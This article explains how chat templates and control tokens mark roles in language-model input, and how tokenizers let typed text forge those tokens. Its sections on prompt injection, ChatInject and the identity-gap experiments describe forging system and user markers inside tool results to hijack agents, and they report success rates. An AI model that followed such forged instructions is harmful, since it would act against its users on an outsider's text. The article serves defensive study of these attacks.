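# The security of special and structural tokens in language model input

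## Tokens, chat templates and roles

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a number, and predicts the next one. Most tokens are words or pieces of words, but a few represent no text and instead mark structure, such as the end of a document or the start of a new message in a conversation. Engineers usually call these special tokens. "Control token", the term Alibaba's Qwen team uses, is clearer because "special" also has a narrower meaning in the software that handles them.

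A modern assistant's input can combine standing instructions from the company behind the application, requests from a user, and material from web pages or emails that neither of them wrote. The model receives all of this as a single sequence, and control tokens are the main sign of where one party's text ends and another's begins. If outside text imitates or produces those tokens, the model may treat a line from a web page as a request from the user.

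### From text to numbers

A tokenizer is a separate program that converts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with a numeric identifier. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, an introduction to the model family, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, a Qwen token covers three to four characters of English text or about one and a half characters of Chinese.

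For Qwen, the procedure yields 151,643 ordinary tokens, numbered from 0 to 151,642. Developers then add the control tokens by hand, numbered from 151,643 upward. A control token's number is called its reserved identifier.

The model first looks up each token identifier in a table with one row per identifier. Each row is a long list of numbers, the input vector for that token. If the tokenizer produces the identifiers i₁, i₂, …, iₙ and the table is E, the model works on the rows E[i₁], E[i₂], …, E[iₙ], together with their order. Training sets the values in every row, for control tokens as well as words. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that a message marker's vector appears at every genuine message boundary during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training therefore has ample opportunity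 to give the vector the meaning "a new speaker starts here".

In the standard design, the model receives only tokens. It has no access to the original characters, the application's records or any field that names the sender, unless the software has turned that information into tokens too. People who inspect a system can easily forget this because they look at text. *Inside the Prompt*, by Kenneth Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer (2026), shows the difference using the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The characters that open a system message become three identifiers (200264, 17360, 200266) when the tokenizer recognises the markers in them, and thirteen when that recognition is switched off. Only 17360, the word "system", appears in both versions. The two look identical on a screen, and under some software settings, characters that somebody typed can become the three-identifier version.

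### What control tokens mark

The Hugging Face forum post *How to understand the special tokens?* lists all 26 tokens that one Qwen tokenizer adds to its ordinary vocabulary. They fall into seven groups.

| What the tokens mark | Reserved identifiers | Declared special |
|---|---|---|
| End of a document | 151643 | yes |
| Start and end of a message | 151644–151645 | yes |
| Regions of an image; image and video placeholders | 151646–151656 | yes |
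| Start and end of a tool call | 151657–151658 | no |
| Gaps in code to fill in; repository and file names | 151659–151664 | no |
| Start and end of a tool result | 151665–151666 | no |
| Start and end of a reasoning passage | 151667–151668 | no |

The last column shows the true-or-false flag that marks a token as special in the tokenizer's configuration file. Each of the 26 entries is a single token with its own vector, so the fourteen flagged as special are the same kind of input to the model as the twelve that are not. The flag matters to the surrounding software, because some of its protections apply only to tokens declared special. However, the library that most people use to load this tokenizer keeps its own list of special tokens, which has thirteen entries and omits the end-of-document token.

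Document markers are the oldest group of tokens discussed here. Developers pack many documents into one long training sequence, and in Qwen an end-of-document token separates them. Some model families also begin every sequence with a start token, but Qwen has no such token.

Model families mark message boundaries differently. Qwen uses one token to start a message and one to end it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a third between the header, which names the role, and the content. PLaMo 2, a Japanese model family, uses a single separator token, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). The tokens that end a message also signal the serving software to stop generating. In gpt-oss, one stop token marks a complete answer and another marks a tool call, so a control token can trigger an action in the surrounding software as well as inform the model.

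A tool is a program the model can call, such as a search engine or an email client, and an assistant that works through tools is usually called an agent. Tool-protocol markers enclose the call, its result, and the reasoning the model produces before it answers. Whether the model or the software around it inserts these markers can differ even within one model family. According to *qwen3 reasoning parser*, in the documentation for the widely used serving engine vLLM, Qwen models up to the July 2025 releases generate the opening reasoning marker. From Qwen3.5 on, the software places that marker in the prompt and the model generates only the closing one.

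Image placeholders mark where an image belongs in the sequence, and the software replaces them with vectors computed from the image. In *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a vLLM forum thread, a developer supplied one image, but the engine found no placeholder for it and did not run.

### Roles and the chat template

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), defines the role as the source of the message. System messages come from OpenAI itself, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the end user. The model produces assistant messages, and programs the model calls produce tool messages. Other companies mostly have no separate developer role and let the application's author write the system message. Reasoning often has its own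 label, which works as another role.

A role is only as trustworthy as the software that assigns it. For example, OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that no model generated, and it describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that an application wants to pass to the model.

The chat template, usually a short script shipped with the tokenizer, turns the list of messages into one sequence by putting control tokens and role names around each message and joining the results. Every model needs the template it was trained with, and templates differ widely. The appendix of *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two templates for the same user message. The template for the LLaDA models begins with a start-of-text token and puts the word "user" between a pair of header markers. The template for the Dream models uses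 Qwen-style message markers and inserts a default system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The user never sees that message, and the developer may not know it is there. Qwen dropped its own default system message with Qwen3. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experiment that changes the role label on otherwise identical text, records the exact opening and closing sequence for every model because no common form exists.

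Much of what looks like structure in a rendered conversation is ordinary text. Role names are the most important case. In Qwen, the word "user" in a message header has identifier 872, the same identifier the tokenizer produces when a line of a web page starts with "user". The word is a label only because a control token precedes it. Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, marked its input with the heading "### Input:", which any Markdown document might contain. The PLaMo 2 developers expected their dedicated separator to reduce such confusion. Developers also often divide system prompts with XML-style tags, which are pairs of labels in angle brackets. As Yeung notes, the tokenizer processes these tags exactly as it does anything a user types, so an outsider who learns their names can open and close them.

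The spelling of a tag does not show whether it is a control token or ordinary text, and the only reliable way to tell is to check the vocabulary. For example, Qwen's template lists the available tools inside one pair of XML-style tags, and instructions in the template tell the model to put its calls inside another pair. The first pair is ordinary text, but the second consists of control tokens 151657 and 151658.

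### One conversation in three forms

Suppose a museum runs a visitor assistant on Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off and a tool that fetches web pages. A visitor has asked a question, and the model has used the tool to request a page from a tourism site. The application's message list now has four entries. The first has the role system and the content "You answer questions about the city museum". The second has the role user and the content "When does the museum open on Sunday?" The third has the role assistant and contains the tool call. The fourth has the role tool and contains the text of the page, "Sunday 10 am to 5 pm". At this stage, each text is stored in its own record with its own role label, and no wording inside a record can change its label.

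The template then joins the four records. The table shows the rendered text in order, with markers described in words, next to the identifiers that the model receives. "Ordinary" means identifiers below 151,643.

| Rendered text, in order | Identifiers | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Message start, "system", line break | 151644, one ordinary, 198 | Application (template) |
| "You answer questions about the city museum", then the tool description | almost all ordinary | Application (developer and template) |
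| Message end, line break, message start, "user", line break | 151645, 198, 151644, 872, 198 | Application (template) |
| "When does the museum open on Sunday?" | ordinary | User |
| Message end, line break, message start, "assistant", line break | 151645, 198, 151644, 77091, 198 | Application (template) |
| Tool-call start, the call, tool-call end | 151657, ordinary, 151658 | Model |
| Message end, line break, message start, "user", line break, tool-result start, line break | 151645, 198, 151644, 872, 198, 151665, 198 | Application (template) |
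| **"Sunday 10 am to 5 pm"** | ordinary | **Outsider (the tourism site)** |
| Line break, tool-result end, message end, line break, message start, "assistant", line break, reasoning start, blank line, reasoning end, blank line | 198, 151666, 151645, 198, 151644, 77091, 198, 151667, 271, 151668, 271 | Application (template) |

The sequence ends partway through a message, after an assistant header and an empty reasoning passage, and the model's answer is whatever it predicts from there. The template switches reasoning off by including the empty passage, so that the model starts from a point where the reasoning has already ended.

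In the seventh row, the rendered text drops the role `tool`, which the page had in the message list. Qwen's documentation says that tool results count as special user messages, and the template accordingly gives the page the same header as the visitor's question, including the identifier 872. Only token 151665 and its closing token distinguish a stranger's web page from the user's message, and neither is declared special. In gpt-oss, the header of a tool message names the tool, so the role itself still distinguishes it from a user message.

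When messages are short, most of the input tokens come from the chat template. A discussion on the Qwen3-8B page at Hugging Face shows the complete sequence of 35 token identifiers for a four-message exchange of greetings. Eleven encode the text of the messages, and the template supplied the other 24, including those for an empty reasoning passage before the last reply that is not in the message list.

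Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model can, in principle, find the source of any passage by reading the role word after the most recent control token. For Qwen, it would also have to check for the tool-result marker. A two-layer network could do this, but training does not force a model to learn the rule, because the style of a passage usually also reveals its author.

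### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

If the tourism site had added a line telling the assistant to email the visitor's conversation to a stranger, that line would have been an attempt at prompt injection. Prompt injection is untrusted text that gets a model to treat it as an instruction from someone with more authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In a direct injection, the user of the application types the text, for example to make a translation service do another task. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in third-party material such as a search result or an email, and the user is often the victim. In the paper's example, an email assistant opens a message from "bob" containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant follows it. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an attempt to get past the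 safety behaviour that the model learned in training, and it need not contradict anything the developer wrote.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI blamed these attacks on a lack of privilege levels. They compared the model to an operating system that runs every program with full rights, whoever supplied it. Their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to rank system text above user text, and user text above tool output. They built the training data in two ways. For lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces in different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with the higher ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction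 in browsing or tool results as conflicting.

OpenAI has since put the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule as an operation on sets. Start with B₀, all possible responses, and go through the roles in order of rank. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

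Each role may narrow the set of responses that the roles above it allow, and an instruction that would leave no allowed response is ignored. Read literally, this formula would let a web page tell the assistant to recommend a particular café, because the request conflicts with nothing the museum or the visitor said. The Model Spec is stricter. It gives tool output, quoted text and images no authority by default, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher role has delegated authority to them.

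A model learns to follow the hierarchy in training, and nothing in the software enforces it. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept revising its messages. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, but about one attack in eight still succeeded.

When this training succeeds, it also makes forged labels more useful to attackers, because a fake user header can mislead only a model that respects roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that assembles prompts for agents, argues that correct labelling becomes a security requirement once a model has learned to give privileged text more influence. Models also learn this from ordinary conversation data, without anyone intending it, because the replies in the data almost always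 obey the system prompt.

### How researchers count successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model follows the injected instructions. Most of the figures for agents come from two benchmarks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In each case, the agent receives a single tool result that already contains the attacker's instruction. Attacks meant to do direct harm succeed if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool, while those meant to steal data succeed only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends them to the attacker. The main results exclude responses that the scoring software could not parse.

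*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on whole tasks in four simulated settings (an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). The agent chooses its own tool calls and may not encounter the planted text. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. Fixed code determines success by checking the state of the simulated setting afterwards, for instance whether the money has left the account.

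InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows an injected instruction placed directly in its input, while AgentDojo measures whether the attacker achieves their goal. Their percentages are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and the same forged text.

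## How typed text becomes a control token

The tourism page in the museum example contained an ordinary sentence, which the tokenizer turned into ordinary tokens. A page can also contain the characters that spell out a control token. Technical documentation often includes them for harmless reasons, and an attacker can add them deliberately. Most software for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, converts those characters into the control token's reserved identifier. The model then receives a message boundary identical to one from the template.

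### The lookup that comes before splitting

Tokenizers work in stages. According to Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, they cut text into chunks, apply an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding to each chunk, and add tokens such as a start-of-sequence marker. Byte-pair encoding usually cannot produce a control token by itself, because control tokens normally have numbers above the range used for ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in Kimi-K2, a model in which five tool-protocol markers have numbers inside that range.

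Typed text can become a control token because the tokenizer checks for special tokens before it encodes ordinary text. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) explain in *Nameless Tokenization* that Hugging Face's fast tokenizers keep a table of added tokens, with the written form and identifier of each, and consult it before byte-pair encoding. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, works in the same order. According to a Japanese developer's note, *llama.cpp の tokenizer でのユーザー定義 special_token の扱いのメモ*, it first replaces each special token in the input with its identifier, then splits and encodes the text in between and joins the results.

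The lookup has a legitimate job. A chat template produces text, so some later step has to turn the markers in that text into identifiers. The fault lies in when this happens. Suppose the tourism page includes the written form of Qwen's message-end marker:

1. The tool fetches the page, and the application stores it in its own record with the role `tool`. At this point the text is harmless.
2. The template inserts the page between its own markers and returns one long string. Nothing in the string records which characters came from the page.
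3. The tokenizer searches the string for entries in its table. It finds the message-end marker everywhere the template wrote it, and once more inside the page. It replaces every occurrence with 151645.
4. Byte-pair encoding converts the remaining text into ordinary tokens.
5. The model fetches the vector for 151645 at each of those positions and has no means of telling the page's copy from the template's.

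Without the lookup, the tokenizer would have split the same characters into ordinary tokens, as in Yeung's GPT-4o example. Someone reading a log that stores only text cannot tell whether the model received the control token or the ordinary ones.

Yang and colleagues trace the fault to using one encoder for both template text, which must be able to produce control tokens, and message content, which must not.

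### The condition for safety

Yang and colleagues also state exactly what a safe encoder must do. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers that the template writes, and let t be any text an attacker might supply. Let E(t) be the set of identifiers that the encoder produces from t. (This E is the encoder, not the table of input vectors in the previous section.) Forgery is impossible if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

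The condition is that no text an attacker can write produces one of the template's control tokens. A single exception violates it, and a default tokenizer allows the most obvious one by converting the written form of a control token into the token itself. Developers of open-weight models cannot keep that written form secret, because they publish it with the tokenizer.

The condition assumes that the attacker controls the text of a message, or of a document that a tool places in one, but cannot submit token identifiers directly. This holds for any service with a text-only interface. The condition covers only real control tokens. Text that merely looks like a boundary can still mislead a model, and so can a persuasive instruction without markers.

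As defined, C contains only the identifiers that the template writes, but a vocabulary may also hold control tokens that its template never uses. Qwen's template, for example, never uses the end-of-document token, although that token separated documents throughout the model's early training. For the condition to cover a real system, C should therefore include every control token.

An encoder can meet the condition by rejecting text that contains a marker or by encoding the marker as ordinary tokens. The main libraries differ in which method they use, and some use neither.

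### What current libraries do

Transformers fails the condition unless the developer turns on `split_special_tokens`, which makes the tokenizer break up the written form of a special token like any other text. The setting is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the library's reference page. In the page's example, a start-of-sequence marker remains one token by default and splits into three pieces with the setting on. The entry for the setting does not mention untrusted text, so a developer who reads it has little reason to change the default.

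OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is much stricter. By default, its main encoding function raises an error when the text contains the written form of a special token, because special tokens "can be used to trick a model", according to a comment in GeneNetwork's copy of the source code. Developers can change this with two parameters. `allowed_special` lists the markers to convert into reserved identifiers, and `disallowed_special` lists the ones that cause an error. A marker on neither list becomes ordinary text. Depending on the parameters, GPT-2's end-of-text marker can produce an error, the single identifier 50256 or seven ordinary tokens. A separate function, `encode_ordinary`, always produces the seven ordinary tokens.

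Libraries built on tiktoken handle markers in input text differently. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, keeps tiktoken's strict default in its text splitter, so a document that quotes a marker can halt the splitter with an error. PyTorch's fine-tuning library torchtune turns the error off and encodes markers as ordinary text.

Many organisations run open-weight models through a serving engine and never call the tokenizer themselves. Zhan and colleagues tested one such engine, vLLM 0.11.0, by placing six chat and tool markers in user messages and in tool results. In both cases, the engine passed all six to the model as reserved identifiers.

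| Software and setting | What a control token's written form becomes |
|---|---|
| Transformers, default | Its reserved identifier |
| Transformers, `split_special_tokens` on | Ordinary tokens if declared special, otherwise its reserved identifier |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | Its reserved identifier |
| tiktoken, default | An error |
| tiktoken, `encode_ordinary` | Ordinary tokens |
| LangChain's tiktoken splitter, default | An error |
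| torchtune's tiktoken-based tokenizer | Ordinary tokens |

### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI described the fault in March 2023 in a note on Chat Markup Language, or ChatML, the message format behind ChatGPT. It published the note on the day it released the ChatGPT API, which lets other programs use the model. Rickard reported at the time in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that developers could not yet use the format directly through the API. OpenAI later removed the note from its Python library, but a copy survives in edwardzjl's *openai's chat markup language* (2023).

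The note shows the same conversation in two forms. The first is a list in which each control token is its own entry, separate from the strings that hold text. A user's message can only fill a string, so nothing a user types can become a token entry. The second is one continuous string, which OpenAI called the "unsafe raw string" format. According to the note, this format "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax".

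OpenAI's ChatML documentation compares the typing of control tokens into user text to SQL injection. If a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can write text that ends the command and begins another. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately, and ChatML's list format applied the same idea to conversations. Many open-weight developers, including Qwen, later adopted ChatML's markers, but their chat templates return a single string, the format OpenAI had called unsafe.

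OpenAI also wrote in the note that marking the source of each text with this format gives an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". That would require more than a safe encoder, since the model also has to treat each text according to its marked source.

A few months later, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini found that a control token could also come from the model's own output. He was using GPT-4 to write code involving GPT-2's tokenizer when the answer suddenly switched to the subject of obesity. The model had generated an end-of-text token and then continued as if a new document had begun. Carlini (2023) reports in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›* that the system ignored the same token when a user typed it. His request had contained an altered spelling of the token, and the model restored the original spelling in its reply.

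Carlini guessed that the serving software stopped at the token that ends a chat reply but had no rule for the older token that ends a document. The model had learned the older token in its early training, so it would then have begun a new text on an unrelated subject. He reported the behaviour to OpenAI on 18 July 2023, and the company told him it was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

Carlini called it a fun bug rather than a real exploit, but it shows that the safety condition covers only text that enters through the encoder. Tokens the model generates join the sequence directly, so an attacker whose text cannot become a control token may still get the model to write one. Carlini described a chatbot that automatically inserts user data into its prompt as a more realistic target. The serving software therefore needs a rule for every control token the model might generate, including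 ones that no template uses.

A later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Model fails to generate after generating special tokens*, appears to describe a related failure. A developer's requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini failed with a message citing special tokens in the input as the cause. The same requests succeeded when the developer limited the reply to 357 tokens or fewer. The developer concluded that tokens in the reply caused the error, although the last ones generated also appeared in the prompt.

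Hugging Face added a partial remedy, the `split_special_tokens` setting, in Transformers 4.32.0 in August 2023, but few developers seem to have noticed it. A year later, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used the Llama 3 tokenizer to show that the defaults were still confusing. Given a short string, the tokenizer added a start-of-text token (128000) that nobody had typed and converted the written end-of-text marker into the real token (128001).

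Karpathy advised developers to turn off both behaviours and add control tokens in separate code. He would have preferred to abolish the recognition of special tokens in strings altogether. He also guessed, without survey data, that about half of existing code had bugs of this kind.

Karpathy thought developers could use the Transformers function `apply_chat_template` for chat models. It takes a list of messages and can return the finished token sequence. Willison (2024), a programmer who discussed Karpathy's post, expected the function to handle markers in messages correctly but wanted confirmation. He also showed that the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini converts the assistant marker to the single identifier 32001 by default, but to six ordinary tokens with the setting on.

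### Two audits of popular models

Yang and colleagues answered that question in 2026, and Willison's expectation was wrong. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub. They discarded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers needed to run code from the repository to load, leaving 256.

For each tokenizer, the researchers rendered sample conversations to find which control tokens the template writes. They then put the written form of those tokens into a user message in several ways, including alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and surrounded by line breaks. They counted a tokenizer as forgeable if any of these texts produced one of the template's reserved identifiers. They tested both the plain encoder and the call that applies the chat template, and repeated every test with `split_special_tokens` on.

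With default settings, typed text could forge control tokens in all 256 tokenizers. It could also do so through the chat-template call in all but one. The call offers no protection because it inserts message content into the string before encoding the string. With the setting on, typed text could still forge control tokens in 56.6% of the tokenizers.

| Model family | Tokenizers tested | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the setting on |
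|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |

Several of these groups are very small, so the percentages for IBM or AllenAI mean little by themselves. The clearer contrast between Qwen and Meta comes from how the developers filled in their configuration files. `split_special_tokens` affects only the tokens that a configuration file declares special, and 56.2% of the audited tokenizers leave at least one control token undeclared. The setting most often missed the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

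The setting has no effect on the twelve added tokens that Qwen3 does not declare special, six of which are tool-protocol markers. If the museum's developer turned the setting on, a message-end marker in the tourism page would be tokenized as ordinary text, but a tool-result marker in the same page would still become token 151665 or 151666. The setting would therefore protect the boundaries between messages but not the tool-result boundary around the web page.

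The setting skips undeclared tokens without an error or a warning, and the documentation doesn't mention this gap. Hugging Face's reference page says only that declaring a token special "mostly changes the normalization behavior", meaning how the tokenizer standardises characters before it looks for matches. Developers may also have a good reason to leave tool markers undeclared. Transformers can omit declared tokens when it converts the model's output back into text, and software that looks for tool calls in that text needs the markers.

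Zhan and colleagues examined the same gap with a different method. They took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so the researchers grouped the ones that behaved identically into 67 distinct configurations.

They encoded the written form of every added token with the setting on and off, then grouped the surviving tokens by function, because model families spell equivalent markers differently. They also checked that an attacker could introduce each token. Its identifier had to appear in the finished prompt when a message contained its written form, and be absent otherwise. This check excludes any marker that the template already writes in the test prompt, even though an attacker could add another copy, so the count is a lower bound.

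The setting missed at least one tool-protocol marker in 33 of the 67 configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 models (64%). Each of the 33 had between one and 19 such markers, with a median of four. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had ten and Qwen3 had six, while Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss had none. The setting also missed a role marker in four models.

Both audits drew on the most downloaded models and must have covered many of the same ones, so they are not fully independent. They also measured different things: one found that 56.6% of tokenizers had at least one forgeable control token, and the other that 64% of models had a forgeable tool-protocol marker. Counting each distinct configuration once lowers Zhan and colleagues' figure to 49%, because widely copied tokenizers such as Qwen's no longer count many times. By any of these measures, the usual remedy fails for about half of the popular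 open-weight models or more.

Download counts only roughly indicate which models organisations run, and neither audit examined live systems. Some operators may already encode outside text separately, while others may run models with custom tokenizer code, which both audits excluded. A forgeable tokenizer also does not guarantee a successful attack, because how much a real identifier helps an attacker varies greatly between models.

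Yang and colleagues also tested 16,415 disguised variants of control tokens' written forms. They created these by changing capitalisation, inserting spaces or invisible characters, using full-width letters, and applying the four Unicode normalisation forms, which are standard ways of making equivalent characters uniform. With default settings, 27.3% of the variants produced a reserved identifier. With `split_special_tokens` on, 5.1% still did, though the share for Qwen3.8-27B was 18.3%.

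These figures probably overstate how well disguising a marker works. Unicode normalisation leaves basic Latin letters and punctuation unchanged, so for many markers the "normalised" variant is identical to the original. Filters that search for the markers' exact written forms also blocked every variant in the test, which suggests that the successful variants still contained an intact marker. The test still shows that the setting can fail even when the attacker's text is not an exact copy of a marker.

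### Why hosted services differ

The audits seem to contradict Edelman and colleagues, who write that special tokens "can never appear" in message content. They say that when a user or a tool sends the written form of a message marker, the tokenizer turns it into several ordinary tokens. Their description fits the list format recommended in OpenAI's ChatML note, which they cite, but not the default behaviour of any of the 256 tokenizers that Yang and colleagues tested.

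The two groups disagree mostly because they studied different systems. Edelman and colleagues ran their agent attacks mainly against commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which customers reach through the companies' own interfaces. Zhan and colleagues studied open-weight models on their own servers and excluded hosted services that reject control-token text. A company that runs its own model can keep template and content separate before anything reaches the encoder, and OpenAI's tokenizer library rejects markers in text by default.

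Outside observations are consistent with this, although the services do not all behave alike. GPT-4 ignored the end-of-text marker when Carlini typed it in 2023. A year later, Karpathy asked ChatGPT to repeat the same marker and it could not. He couldn't tell whether the service had deleted the characters or confused the model in some other way.

Sourcegraph, which makes AI tools for programmers, chose to refuse such text. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complains that its assistant will not read files from a project about language models because they contain a message marker. According to the reply, the refusal is a deliberate guard against prompt injection. Refusing the text meets the safety condition, but it makes the tool useless for people whose work involves these markers. Another participant suggested replacing the markers with a harmless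 equivalent, as web software does with characters that have special meaning in HTML.

None of this proves that a hosted service meets the condition, because customers see only the text they send and receive, not the identifiers in between. An error or a missing marker shows that the service did something to the input, but not that it treats every control token the same way. For commercial models, the claim that content never contains control tokens therefore rests on the companies' design and on indirect evidence.

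A hosted interface does not by itself make an open-weight model safe either. Many companies host models such as Qwen3, and some may run them on vLLM or similar software with its default settings. Their customers see the same kind of text interface that OpenAI offers, but markers in a web page may still reach the model as reserved identifiers. Zhan and colleagues faced this uncertainty when they compared their attack rates for Qwen3-8B with earlier ones, because the earlier researchers had used a hosted service and nobody outside the company could tell which tokens the model had received.

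## How much a control token's identifier adds to a forged message

A forged marker can influence a model through its text, which looks like a message boundary, and through a control token's reserved identifier, which the model receives if the tokenizer converts that text. An encoder that meets the safety condition removes the identifier but leaves the text, so how much the encoder helps depends on how much of an attack's success comes from the identifier. In 2026, researchers measured the identifier's contribution at anywhere from almost nothing to about 75 percentage points, and in some tests the identifier made the attack weaker.

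### What ChatInject left open

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) showed in *ChatInject* how much a forged template can help an attacker. They started with an injection in a tool result that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and then stated the attacker's request. They then kept the wording but wrapped the opening line in the target model's system-message markers and the request in its user-message markers. Across six open-weight models, average attack success rose from 5.18% to 32.05% in three of AgentDojo's settings and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent.

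The increase varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4%, while Grok-2 rose from 6.1% to 19.3%. Grok-2's template has little more than a light separator between roles, which Chang and colleagues think gave the forgery less authority.

These figures do not show which property caused the effect, because the researchers used hosted services and could not see which tokens the models received.

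Two of their other tests are relevant but inconclusive. In one, they respelled the markers with near-identical characters from other alphabets, and success on Qwen3-235B fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as with no template. The respelling removed the identifiers, but it also replaced familiar text with strings the model would rarely have seen. In the other, they attacked each model with other models' templates. Qwen's vocabulary contains none of gpt-oss's message markers, so a gpt-oss template can affect a Qwen model only through its text. The gpt-oss template raised success on Qwen3-235B from 17.5% to 36.0% on AgentDojo but lowered it from 8.6% to 3.0% on InjecAgent.

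### Holding the text fixed

Zhan and colleagues separated the two properties in September 2026 by encoding the same text in different ways. They ran open-weight models on their own servers and sent token identifiers directly to the models, so they controlled which tokens represented each forged marker.

They used cases from InjecAgent and replaced the tool result in each with a forged block. The block closes the tool result, opens a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then opens a new user message, using four control tokens in all. An attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. Three conditions contain exactly the same characters:

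- **Reserved:** each forged marker keeps its reserved identifier, as it would under default settings.
- **Split:** each forged marker becomes ordinary tokens, as it would with `split_special_tokens` on.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved identifiers, but the researchers break up ordinary words at the start of the tool result until the input has as many tokens as in Split.

A fourth condition, Plain text, replaces the markers with written labels such as "System:".

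Matched is there because splitting a marker does more than remove its identifier. Qwen's message-start marker, for example, turns from one token into six. Across the models, the whole block grows by between 7 and 33 tokens, and this alone might change how a model behaves. A direct comparison of Reserved with Split would mix the two effects. Matched has the same number of extra tokens as Split, so the remaining difference comes from the identifiers. The researchers call it the identity gap:

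identity gap = success under Matched − success under Split

If the control is biased, it probably understates the identifier's effect. Matched breaks words into pieces that the tokenizer would not normally produce, while Split uses the tokenizer's usual encoding of the marker's text. If the odd pieces confuse the model, they would lower success under Matched and shrink the gap.

### Results for four model families

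The researchers ran 400 cases of each InjecAgent attack type on each model, repeated every run three to five times, and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives average success rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
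| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
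| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

For direct harm on GLM-4.5, success was 71.1% under Matched and 11.1% under Split, an identity gap of 60.0 points. Success under Reserved was 71.5%, so the extra tokens account for 0.4 of the 60.4 points between Reserved and Split. Reserved and Matched are similarly close in every row.

On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the same characters were far less effective without their identifiers. On Llama and Seed-OSS, these split markers did even worse than plain labels such as "System:".

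On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the text of the markers raised direct-harm success from 20.4% to 75.3%, and the identifiers added only 8.1 points. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered success on Qwen3-8B by 39 points but changed it by less than ten points on every other model.

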